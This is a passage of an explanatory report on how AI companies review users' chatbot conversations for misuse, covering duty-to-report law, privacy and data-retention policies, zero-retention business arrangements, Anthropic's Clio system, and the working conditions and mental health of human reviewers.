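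The courts have not settled these questions. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a suit over a murder-suicide, a judge denied at least part of OpenAI's motion to dismiss, according to the plaintiffs' law firm, Hagens Berman. That suit accuses OpenAI of bypassing safety measures before releasing GPT-4o, so it could succeed even if the company had no duty to warn.

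Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects to treating chatbots as defective products because he regards their answers as speech. He also says the causes of an atrocity are often unclear, and worries that strict rules would make chatbots less useful to people who need them, according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

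### What the law requires developers to report

Within weeks of Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers told OpenAI to improve its safety measures quickly or face legislation, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms. Bill C-34, as introduced, covers chatbots but lets each company choose its own threshold for calling the police.

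Existing American and European laws cover parts of the problem.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it does about threats |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | Providers of certain electronic communication services | Allows them to tell the authorities in an emergency, but does not require it |
| California's SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots | Requires a protocol for suicidal users, including referral to crisis services |
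| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers of the most advanced models | Requires a report within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Hosting services | Requires them to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety |

SB 53 concerns events such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over one. It sounds close to what the Tumbler Ridge families want, but one user's plan to attack a school would not normally count. It is also unclear whether the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, and Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that it did.

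The European rule comes closest to a general duty to report violence. It applies once a company suspects a crime, a lower threshold than OpenAI's standard of imminent and credible risk, and it does not require the user to name a target. However, the rule covers hosting services, and a private conversation with a chatbot is less clearly hosting than a public post on a social network.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, favours mandatory reporting of violent threats. He thinks companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones overseeing its safety systems. A legal duty to report would make it harder for an executive to overrule an investigator for commercial reasons, but it would not help the investigator decide which users were dangerous.

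### The harm from reporting too much

A law that fined companies for missed threats but not for mistaken reports would encourage them to report doubtful cases to the police, most of which would probably be harmless.

Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, interviewed people who send and receive reports of online child abuse in the United States. They found that law enforcement officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Many reports lacked information that would have helped. Sending police many vague reports about violent conversations could similarly delay them in reaching someone like Van Rootselaar.

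Software that monitors pupils' messages for schools produces many false alarms. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that software used in Lawrence, Kansas, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials had judged almost two-thirds of them harmless. That share probably doesn't apply to OpenAI's referrals, which follow more checks, but it suggests how many people a company could report if it skipped those checks.

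The same investigation described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee who made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while classmates were teasing her about her tan. The school's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her the same morning, strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence, which left little opportunity for anyone to read the rest of the chat and ask what she had meant.

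A school made that report, but an AI developer's mistake could have similar consequences. Like the father whom Google reported over a medical photograph, a user may lose an account and face an investigation even if the police clear them. A visit from armed officers can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. And OpenAI may not know who typed the message, because people share accounts and thieves steal them.

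Fear of being reported could also keep people from seeking help. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states as they introduced duties for therapists to warn, and estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided risky patients. Other differences between the states could explain some of the increase. Chatbots aren't a substitute for treatment, so driving people away from chatbots may do less harm than driving them away from therapists.

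A developer can reduce these harms by sending the police both sides of the conversation and a note of what its staff don't know about the user. For a user who seems distressed but has not begun to prepare, a crisis team may be more suitable than armed police, if the local authorities have one. Both measures still depend on the reviewer distinguishing distress from planning. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI got help with that from mental health and behavioural experts only after it had closed Van Rootselaar's first account.

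## What review costs users in privacy

Reviewers can tell distress from planning only by reading what distressed people write. Most of the people whose conversations they open have not planned anything, and those people lose some privacy even if the reviewer dismisses the flag within a minute.

In the worked example, reviewers read about 1,000 harmless conversations out of 100 million each day. Someone who had one conversation a day would have roughly a one in 270 chance of a stranger reading at least one of them in a year. Crime novelists, security researchers and nurses who ask about overdoses would face a much higher risk than people who ask for recipes.

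### What staff may read and how long companies keep it

OpenAI says authorised employees and contractors may open a ChatGPT user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, help with a support request, handle legal matters, or improve its models. Opting out of model training rules out only the last of these. OpenAI logs all access, and staff must complete privacy and security training before they can open user content.

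Turning off the Keep Activity setting in Google's Gemini app stops Google from using future chats to train its models, unless the user sends feedback. But according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers may still read those chats to protect Google, its users and the public. Anthropic employees cannot read Claude users' conversations by default, but they may do so with the user's consent or to enforce the company's rules. Opting out of training therefore does not prevent misuse review at either company.

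The companies differ more in how long they keep what they find. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives fixed periods, while OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) sets no limit for content or accounts that the company has banned.

| | When the user deletes a chat | Flagged, banned or reviewed chats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons | No stated limit after a ban |
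| Anthropic | Erased within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons, disputes and rule-breaking | Up to two years after an automated flag |
| Google | Chats that a person has reviewed are not erased | Up to three years after human review |

Anthropic's two-year retention period starts when software flags a conversation, so a harmless conversation can be kept because of a mistaken flag. Anthropic does not promise to delete it sooner if a reviewer dismisses the flag, and it may also keep the classifier's scores for up to seven years. In the worked example, the classifier flags about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, so 73 million would be stored after two years. If only the monitor's flags counted, the total would be 730,000. Anthropic's real totals could be very different, but the number kept depends heavily on the stage at which a company treats a conversation as flagged.

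Some kinds of training can also be exempt from an opt-out. Under an earlier privacy policy, Anthropic could use flagged conversations to improve its detection of misuse, even though it otherwise promised not to train on users' chats.

Meta describes its review more loosely. Inshorts' *What does Meta's privacy policy say as workers claim they saw recordings* quotes Meta as saying that it will sometimes review people's interactions with its AI, and that this "may be automated or manual". Users could not infer from that wording that objecting to training would keep reviewers from reading their chats. Meta decides case by case how long to keep what it calls "Related Service Data" from its AI app, but it is unclear whether this category includes chats.

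Four contractors who rated Meta's chatbot for training purposes said they repeatedly saw chats with users' names, phone numbers and email addresses, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*. One, who read thousands of chats a week, saw personal information in more than half of them. Users had typed some of these details themselves, and Meta had placed others beside the chat. The contractors were not looking for misuse, but a misuse reviewer who needs an account's history would probably see at least as much.

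### What OpenAI disclosed in August 2025

Many ChatGPT users learned about human review from a long blog post that OpenAI published in August 2025 about how ChatGPT responds to people in mental distress. Partway through, OpenAI explained that a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others. If those reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI might tell the police.

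Al-Sibai collected the reactions, most of them angry. The novelist John Darnielle and others doubted that armed police would help someone in a mental health crisis. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, worried about lawyers who use AI to sort evidence, because criminal defence lawyers write about crimes all the time. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would stop someone from typing threats in another person's name to send the police to that person's door.

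Sam Altman had recently called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy that people have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor, which made the disclosure harder to accept. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because therapists sometimes have to warn others about a patient, as in *Tarasoff*. But patients usually hear about that exception at their first appointment, whereas ChatGPT's users had been confiding in it for years before the disclosure.

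Ari Cohn, a free-speech lawyer, thought OpenAI's critics had caused this by blaming the company for what unwell users did. Six months later, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people criticized OpenAI for reporting too little. OpenAI had banned the attacker's first account and decided not to call the police before it published the August post.

OpenAI also keeps wider discretion than the post suggested. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets it share personal data with the authorities, other companies in the industry or other third parties if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms or the law. Its US policy of May 2026 has the same clause. OpenAI might never use the clause so broadly, but the limits on reporting depend on the company's restraint as well as its contract.

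In October 2025, OpenAI said that it finds malicious users by looking for patterns in their behavior rather than at isolated exchanges, to avoid disrupting everyone else's work, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported. This should reduce the number of people whom investigators wrongly suspect, but it also means that investigators read much more of what a suspected user has written.

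### Whether people hold back

There is no direct evidence on whether review stops vulnerable people from confiding in chatbots, as Bélisle-Pipon fears, but research on similar situations gives some reason for concern.

Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, asked people health questions through an animated character on a screen. Some participants believed a person was operating the character, and others believed it was fully automated. Those who thought no person was involved reported less fear of revealing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to open up. The possibility of review may have a smaller effect on ChatGPT users, since a reviewer will probably never read their conversations and certainly won't be listening live.

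Other researchers have looked at what people did after learning of government surveillance. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared visits to terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Visits fell by at least a fifth. Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, found that people also searched Google less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

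Interest in terrorism may have been falling for other reasons, and a secret government programme is more frightening than a company's abuse team. But these readers were looking up lawful information in an encyclopedia, which suggests that fear of being watched affects innocent people too.

Many chatbot users may share sensitive information freely because they don't know how companies handle their data. For *It's a Fair Game* (2024), Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and examined sensitive disclosures in real ChatGPT conversations. Interviewees weighed privacy against usefulness but often misunderstood the risks, and the chatbots' humanlike manner encouraged them to reveal more. If they are typical, a news story about a police visit might change users' behaviour far more than a sentence in a privacy policy, which will affect hardly anyone.

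Developers could measure this from usage totals, without surveying users. OpenAI, for example, could compare how often people asked about abuse, drug use or violent thoughts in the weeks before and after the August 2025 post. A drop would be better evidence than anything published so far, though it would not prove that the post was the cause.

### What American law allows

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government, but not against searches that a private company makes on its own initiative. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents did not need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen.

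Police may need a warrant to open a reported file if no one at the company has opened it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse. Google reported them without any employee opening them, and a police officer then opened them without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that this was an unlawful search because the officer had learned more from the files than Google had. Two other federal appeals courts had accepted similar searches.

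If courts apply the *Wilson* reasoning to chatbots, the police could more easily read a conversation that OpenAI's staff had read than one that only software had flagged. Human review would then reduce the user's legal protection as well as their privacy.

The Constitution does apply if a company searches on behalf of the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), private railways tested workers for drugs under federal regulations. Some of the regulations permitted tests without requiring them, but the Supreme Court treated even those tests as government searches because the government had encouraged them and wanted to share the results.

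If Congress responded to Tumbler Ridge by ordering developers to search conversations for violent plans, a defendant could argue that every scan was a government search without a warrant and ask the court to exclude the evidence. The law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but not to search for it. A similar law on violence would be safer in court, although a company could avoid the duty to report by not searching.

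The Federal Trade Commission can take action against businesses that deceive people about their privacy. A developer that promised never to read conversations and then read them could face such action even though the Fourth Amendment did not apply.

### What European law requires

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies, like governments, need a legal basis for using personal data, whether a person or software reads it. For monitoring that no law requires, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" and those of others in preventing abuse, fraud and security risks. Google gives a similar basis for reviewing suspicious activity.

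To rely on legitimate interests, a company must show that it needs to use the data and that users' rights do not outweigh its reasons. Users can object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. An objection would almost certainly fail if the user seemed to be planning an attack, but it would have a better chance if the user were a novelist whose chapters had set off the filters ten times.

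The GDPR has stricter rules for information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots. A company can't justify using such data by its legitimate interests alone. A developer would therefore find it harder to defend reviewing a conversation about someone's depression than one about malware, even though the conversation about depression is the one a reviewer might be checking for signs of violence.

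Companies also must not keep personal data longer than they need it. OpenAI's open-ended right to keep banned content is therefore harder to defend than Anthropic's two-year retention period, though a regulator could decide that two years is also too long for a conversation flagged by mistake.

European law sometimes favours human review. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, and often gives the person affected a right to have a human intervene. A ban might count as serious for someone who depends on Claude for their work, and that user could then insist that someone at Anthropic read the conversation.

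Europeans have more rights over monitoring than Americans do, but they are probably not monitored any less. OpenAI's European and American policies both allow the company to monitor any content that people submit or exchange on its services.

### Requests from governments and courts

Police can also request the conversations that a company keeps for its reviewers. OpenAI divides government requests into requests for details such as names, email addresses and payment records, requests for the content of conversations, and emergency requests when someone's life or physical safety is at risk. It expects legal process, such as a search warrant, for requests for content.

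| Type of request | July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's transparency page. Requests for content nearly doubled in half a year, and the other two kinds almost tripled, perhaps because ChatGPT gained users or because more detectives realised that a suspect's chats could be useful. The table leaves out national security requests, which American law lets OpenAI report only as a range. For the second half of 2025, that range was 0 to 249.

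These numbers are small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of the content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests.

OpenAI now makes referrals to law enforcement more often than governments demand content from it. Governments made 146 demands for content in six months, and OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the following three. For someone worried about the police reading their chats, OpenAI's criteria for referral may now matter more than the rules on warrants.

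Private lawsuits can also reach stored conversations. In the copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it never had their data.

### Why zero data retention causes the sharpest conflict

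A law firm that uploads a client's documents to a chatbot may have promised that nobody outside the firm will see them. Zero data retention helps the firm keep that promise, because the provider stores no text that its staff could open or a court could demand.

But without stored conversations, investigators would lose the kind of evidence they relied on in the Takaichi and bird flu cases. An outside tip would lead them only to an account's billing and login records. A developer that discovered a new jailbreak could not check who had already used it. Banned users can also exploit a no-storage arrangement, as the chikungunya platform did.

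Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later ask about remote access or which security tools can detect an intruder. Each question is ordinary for someone working in computer security, but together they might reveal an attack.

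To catch such patterns, Anthropic keeps conversations with what it calls Covered Models for 30 days, or longer if they are part of a safety investigation. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models as of November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5.2.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, also declined because the rule would have exposed its private test questions. In an August 2026 risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic wrote that the rule could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

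The following week, OpenAI announced it would keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which keeps the text either in storage the customer controls or encrypted with the customer's keys on OpenAI's servers. Software looks for patterns across related exchanges. If it finds one, OpenAI receives a label for the type of activity, and the customer receives a fuller alert. Customers who appeal can choose to share the text.

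Private Safety Processing protects confidential work but gives up the human judgement of intent and nuance that OpenAI values elsewhere. OpenAI may have to decide whether to cut off a hospital or a security firm based only on a label. If the customer refuses to share the conversation, nobody at OpenAI can check whether the software was right.

Under an arrangement it calls Safety Retention, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing before doing so. It may then store conversations that its classifiers flag, and people may read them. The notice makes the promise of zero data retention more trustworthy, but it also gives a guilty customer time to stop or switch to another company's model.

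Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the substitute it announced in September, entered public beta in November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can then compare the alert with the stored text. Until customers can switch to this system, Anthropic lets eligible ones use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal work, though it can withdraw this permission.

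| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or its cloud partner, for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI zero data retention | Nowhere after processing | Nobody, except for suspected child abuse images |
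| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI Safety Retention | With OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

Leaving the review to the customer should work well when an employee misbehaves or a thief steals the company's login. Anthropic says stolen credentials are hard to detect without monitoring. A bank's own staff would know better than Anthropic whether an employee should be scanning a server at midnight, and they already have permission to see the bank's data.

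Sending alerts to the customer would work badly if the customer were the attacker. If a company were secretly copying Claude or buying parts for a weapons programme, the alerts would go to the people responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore have to be careful about which customers they accept, much as they vet scientists before giving them access to advanced biology.

Ordinary users cannot get any of these arrangements. Axios notes that OpenAI's zero data retention does not cover its free or paid consumer plans. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to leave a violent partner therefore has less protection from human readers than a bank that asks it to check a spreadsheet. Companies have a reason for this, since they can vet a bank and sign a contract with it but may know only a consumer's email address. But consumers probably write more that they wouldn't want a stranger to read.

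### Ways to expose less

A company can reduce users' exposure by limiting who can open conversations and logging each access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Logging discourages an employee from looking up an ex-partner, but only if someone checks the log. An outside auditor could compare the log with the flags to look for conversations that staff had no reason to open.

Redaction hides identifying details from the reviewer. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside contractors. When people let Anthropic train on their chats, the company unlinks the chats from their user IDs before anyone reads them, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Meta changes the pitch of voice recordings from its Quest headsets before reviewers hear them.

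Removing an account name does not protect a user who has typed that name into the chat, as the Meta contractors found. Redaction can also hide what a misuse reviewer needs. In a threat against a school, the name of the school may show how serious the user is. A developer could cover such details at first and let the reviewer uncover them, and record why, if the rest of the conversation looked dangerous. This would keep many innocent people's details hidden and add a few seconds to the review of serious cases.

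Having a second model read flagged conversations before a person does probably does the most to protect privacy, since the monitor in the worked example removes 99% of the false flags. But some users will not be much more comfortable with software reading everything, especially if a person can later see what it found.

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes a related objection to the new business systems. Even if employees cannot see the text, the company's software still has to decrypt and read it. When the two companies announced these systems, neither had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper.

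Engineers are working on ways to prove that only approved software has read the data. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed part of a chip that the machine's operator cannot inspect. It can be combined with remote attestation, a cryptographic check that shows an outsider which program is running there. Together they could let users rely less on trust in company policy. Tetali lists appeals, emergencies and software updates among the unsolved problems. Appeals are difficult because someone has to explain a decision about text that nobody at the company can see.

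### How Clio works

Developers also want to know how people use their models in general, and they can often learn this without reading individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) described Anthropic's system for doing so in *Clio*. It works in five steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description of features such as its topic, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
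2. Another program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions with similar numbers into clusters.
3. Claude gives each cluster a title and a summary, again without private details. The system drops clusters that contain too few users or conversations.
4. Claude checks the remaining summaries and removes any that might still identify someone.
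5. The system arranges the clusters into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

An analyst using Clio might see that many people had asked for help with job applications, but not what any of them had written. Anthropic says its employees get no access to the original conversations when it uses Clio for research or to study overall use.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on about 20,000 artificial conversations they had created in several languages, with topics known in advance. Clio recovered the right topics 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The researchers also used Claude to look for private information at each stage, and found less of it as the data moved through the system and almost none in the final summaries.

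Clio may be less accurate in practice because real conversations wander between subjects more than artificial ones do. In the privacy test, a model checked the work of similar models and might have overlooked the same details they did. Clio also has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, such as a limit on how much any single person's data can change the published result.

Clio has helped find misuse that involves many accounts, such as a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the cluster looked coordinated. The researchers also compared clusters with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful translation requests and flagged harmless conversations about fighting monsters in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

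To ban the spammers, Anthropic had to connect the cluster to particular accounts. Some of the privacy rules for research therefore cannot apply to enforcement, and the company lets only authorised staff see enforcement results. Investigators use Clio to decide where to look, and may then read conversations as they would in any other case.

Clio would be very unlikely to find one person planning a shooting. A single conversation is too small to form a cluster, so the software would either drop it or group it with similar conversations, such as crime fiction. Lowering the minimum cluster size would make such a person easier to find, but it would also expose more innocent people with unusual problems.

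The system would also have trouble detecting a weapons project whose requests all looked like ordinary engineering, because it would put their summaries in the same clusters as real engineering work. Anthropic excluded customers with zero data retention from the analysis, so their conversations would not appear in any cluster.

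## Who the reviewers are and how they work

When Clio flags a suspicious cluster of conversations, a person still has to read them. AI companies disclose little about who does this. Most reporting on the people who work on chatbots covers two other groups, whose work and conditions are different.

| Work | What the person reads | What happens as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | Examples of harmful text or images | A filter learns to recognise similar material |
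| Rating replies | Real chats, most of them ordinary | The chatbot's style and accuracy improve |
| Enforcing rules | Flagged chats and account histories | The user keeps the account, loses it or, rarely, hears from the police |

### Employees, contractors and missing numbers

OpenAI's moderation page says that "our team" may review flagged content. For business customers, that team includes other companies' staff. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in June 2026, names the firms that handle these customers' data. TaskUs staff in the Philippines moderate content, as do Accenture staff in the Philippines, the United States and Canada. OpenAI may send these firms samples of what its models flag, which they can use only to help OpenAI with its review.

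The list covers business products and the API, which developers use to build on OpenAI's models, but not the consumer version of ChatGPT. It therefore does not show who reads an ordinary user's flagged chat. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said in its August 2025 post that the small team that reviews violent threats is "trained on our usage policies" and authorised to ban accounts.

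Job advertisements show how OpenAI divides the work. The *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations* decides how much of the review software, outsourcing firms and OpenAI's own employees each do, based on risk, quality and cost, and checks whether the outsourcing firms meet their targets. The *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* handles urgent escalations. That job requires at least five years' experience and rotating shifts that include nights and holidays, and it pays $189,000 to $210,000 a year.

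Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its advertisement for an *Enforcement Operations Lead* is for someone to manage outside content moderation firms and set their targets. Its advertisement for a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) offers $245,000 to $285,000 to someone who will train "review partners", check their decisions and personally examine new or ambiguous material. Neither advertisement names the partners or gives their pay.

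Anthropic also recruits specialists in dangerous subjects. In July 2026 it had 32 openings for roles meant to prevent misuse, including analysts for nuclear weapons and for chemicals and explosives, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). These specialists probably work more like the investigators in the weapons cases than like reviewers clearing a queue. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, but that figure includes people who test models, so it is not a count of reviewers.

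A count of reviewers would most naturally appear in the companies' European transparency reports. In its report on 2024, OpenAI described its reviewers as "human agents trained on our Usage Policies" and said that internal experts regularly checked their decisions and retrained those who kept making the same mistakes. It did not say how many agents there were, who employed them or which languages they read, though it did describe how well its moderation software handles different languages. OpenAI's covering letter for 2025 leaves staffing to separate spreadsheets, and Anthropic's overview for the same year has no reviewer numbers. Microsoft says its reviewers are employees and Google calls its own "authorised", but neither description includes a number.

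A reviewer who knows no Japanese would have needed a translation to understand the slogans in the campaign against Takaichi. Translation software can give the literal meaning but may miss slang or a joke that can change how serious a threat sounds.

OpenAI may soon have to publish more about its reviewers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties four months later (Olaizola Rosenblat, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, 2026). Services of this size must report how many moderators they have for each EU language, and the moderators' qualifications, training and support (DFRLab, *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023). However, OpenAI could argue that this requirement does not cover the people who review private chats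 about violence, because ChatGPT was designated as a search engine and they do not moderate search results.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train a filter. Sama's workers were therefore not reviewing ChatGPT users' conversations, although news reports often call them ChatGPT's moderators.

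Billy Perrigo described the labellers' conditions in *TIME* in January 2023. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, of which the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2. They told Perrigo they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said it was 70. One man said a graphic sexual passage had given him recurring visions.

In February 2022, Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal under American law. OpenAI said it had not asked for the illegal ones. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI that month, eight months early.

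Some of the workers petitioned Kenya's parliament in July 2023 to investigate OpenAI and Sama (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They said that their temporary contracts had not properly described the work, according to Truthout, an American news site. OpenAI acknowledged to ITWeb Africa that the work was "challenging" (*OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*). It had earlier said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that workers could refuse assignments without penalty, according to the Kenyan outlet Business Today.

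The main Kenyan court cases concern Sama's moderation of Facebook posts for Meta, which ended in 2023. Daniel Motaung and a separate group of more than 180 moderators accuse Meta and its partners of human trafficking, unfair dismissal and union busting. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could be sued in Kenya over the dismissals, although it has no office there. A lower court was due to give further rulings on 12 February 2026 but postponed them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators have since sued for 3.6 billion shillings (roughly $28 million).

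Sama announced in April 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a later contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Kenya's parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations, according to Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates employers. Tech workers have challenged the bill in court and blame lobbying by technology companies for it (Nderi, *Kenya*, 2025).

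The Sama case is good evidence that little of what a developer pays may reach the reviewers, but it is weak evidence about the people who enforce OpenAI's rules today, because they work for different firms in other countries under unpublished contracts.

### Contractors who read chats to improve the answers

In September 2026, the public learned that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations under the codename Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) is based on leaked instructions, internal messages and some of the prompts. A contractor reads the conversation, summarises what the user wants, then rates several possible replies. Under the instructions, replies should be helpful, natural and "appropriately warm".

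These contractors do not decide whether anyone has broken a rule, but their instructions are to escalate tasks that raise "potential safety concerns", so a person hired to judge ChatGPT's tone may be the first to notice a threat. OpenAI has removed the username by then, and it is unclear whether anyone can trace an escalated chat back to an account.

The contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Software tries to remove personal details first but can miss some.

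Not everyone dislikes this work. A freelancer on Outlier, an AI training platform, told the journalism site Nieman Lab that most of her projects paid $17 to $20 an hour and that the income was "incredibly helpful". Her tasks include checking whether a cover letter written by Meta AI mentions the right experience. Anthropic says it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers and makes subcontractors follow wellbeing rules for sensitive content, according to the news agency AFP. But checking cover letters carries little risk of trauma, so the freelancer's pay and experience are weak evidence about the work of reviewing violent threats.

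### What the work does to people's health

The highest published rates of illness come from the lawsuits against Meta. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the moderators who were suing. He diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and depression, and rated the symptoms severe or extremely severe in 81% of cases. Most had left the job at least a year earlier.

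These are clinical assessments rather than survey answers, but the 144 were volunteers from among people already suing, and Kanyanya had no comparison group. Many were also migrants who had lost their income. The 81% therefore can't be taken as the rate among moderators in general.

*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), by Spence and colleagues, is a better guide to ordinary moderators. The researchers surveyed 213 moderators with standard questionnaires, and more than a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material more often had more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. The link was weaker for moderators who had supportive colleagues and heard that their work mattered. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it cannot establish cause,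 and it would miss people who had become too ill to work.

In *Witnessing images of extreme violence* (2014), Feinstein, Audet and Waknine found a similar pattern among 116 journalists who handled violent footage in three newsrooms. Frequent exposure predicted more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety, and how often the journalists watched mattered more than how long.

Most of this research concerns images and video, whereas a chatbot reviewer mainly reads. Text may be easier to bear, although the labellers at Sama read only text for most of their contract and still described lasting harm. Chatbot reviewers may also face a strain that the surveys of moderators did not measure, because they may see warning signs before a killing, whereas a moderator who removes a video of one sees it afterwards. The OpenAI staff who wanted to report Jesse Van Rootselaar learned eight months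 later that she had killed eight people.

### Whether protections work

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested whether changing how images appeared would make them less upsetting for working reviewers at Google, and measured the reviewers' mood with a standard questionnaire (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). Showing images in grey significantly reduced the emotional impact, but blurring them completely made the job harder.

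Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested a compromise in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*. Online workers saw blurred images and could reveal parts of them when they needed to. This reduced the emotional impact without making the workers slower or less accurate. But the workers were not professional moderators, and neither experiment could show whether fewer people became ill after a year in the job.

Reviewers can't understand blurred text, so the nearest equivalent protection would be a short, neutral summary that tells them what kind of material to expect, with the original one click away. They could then prepare for a description of child abuse or pass it to a colleague. They should still read the original before making a serious decision.

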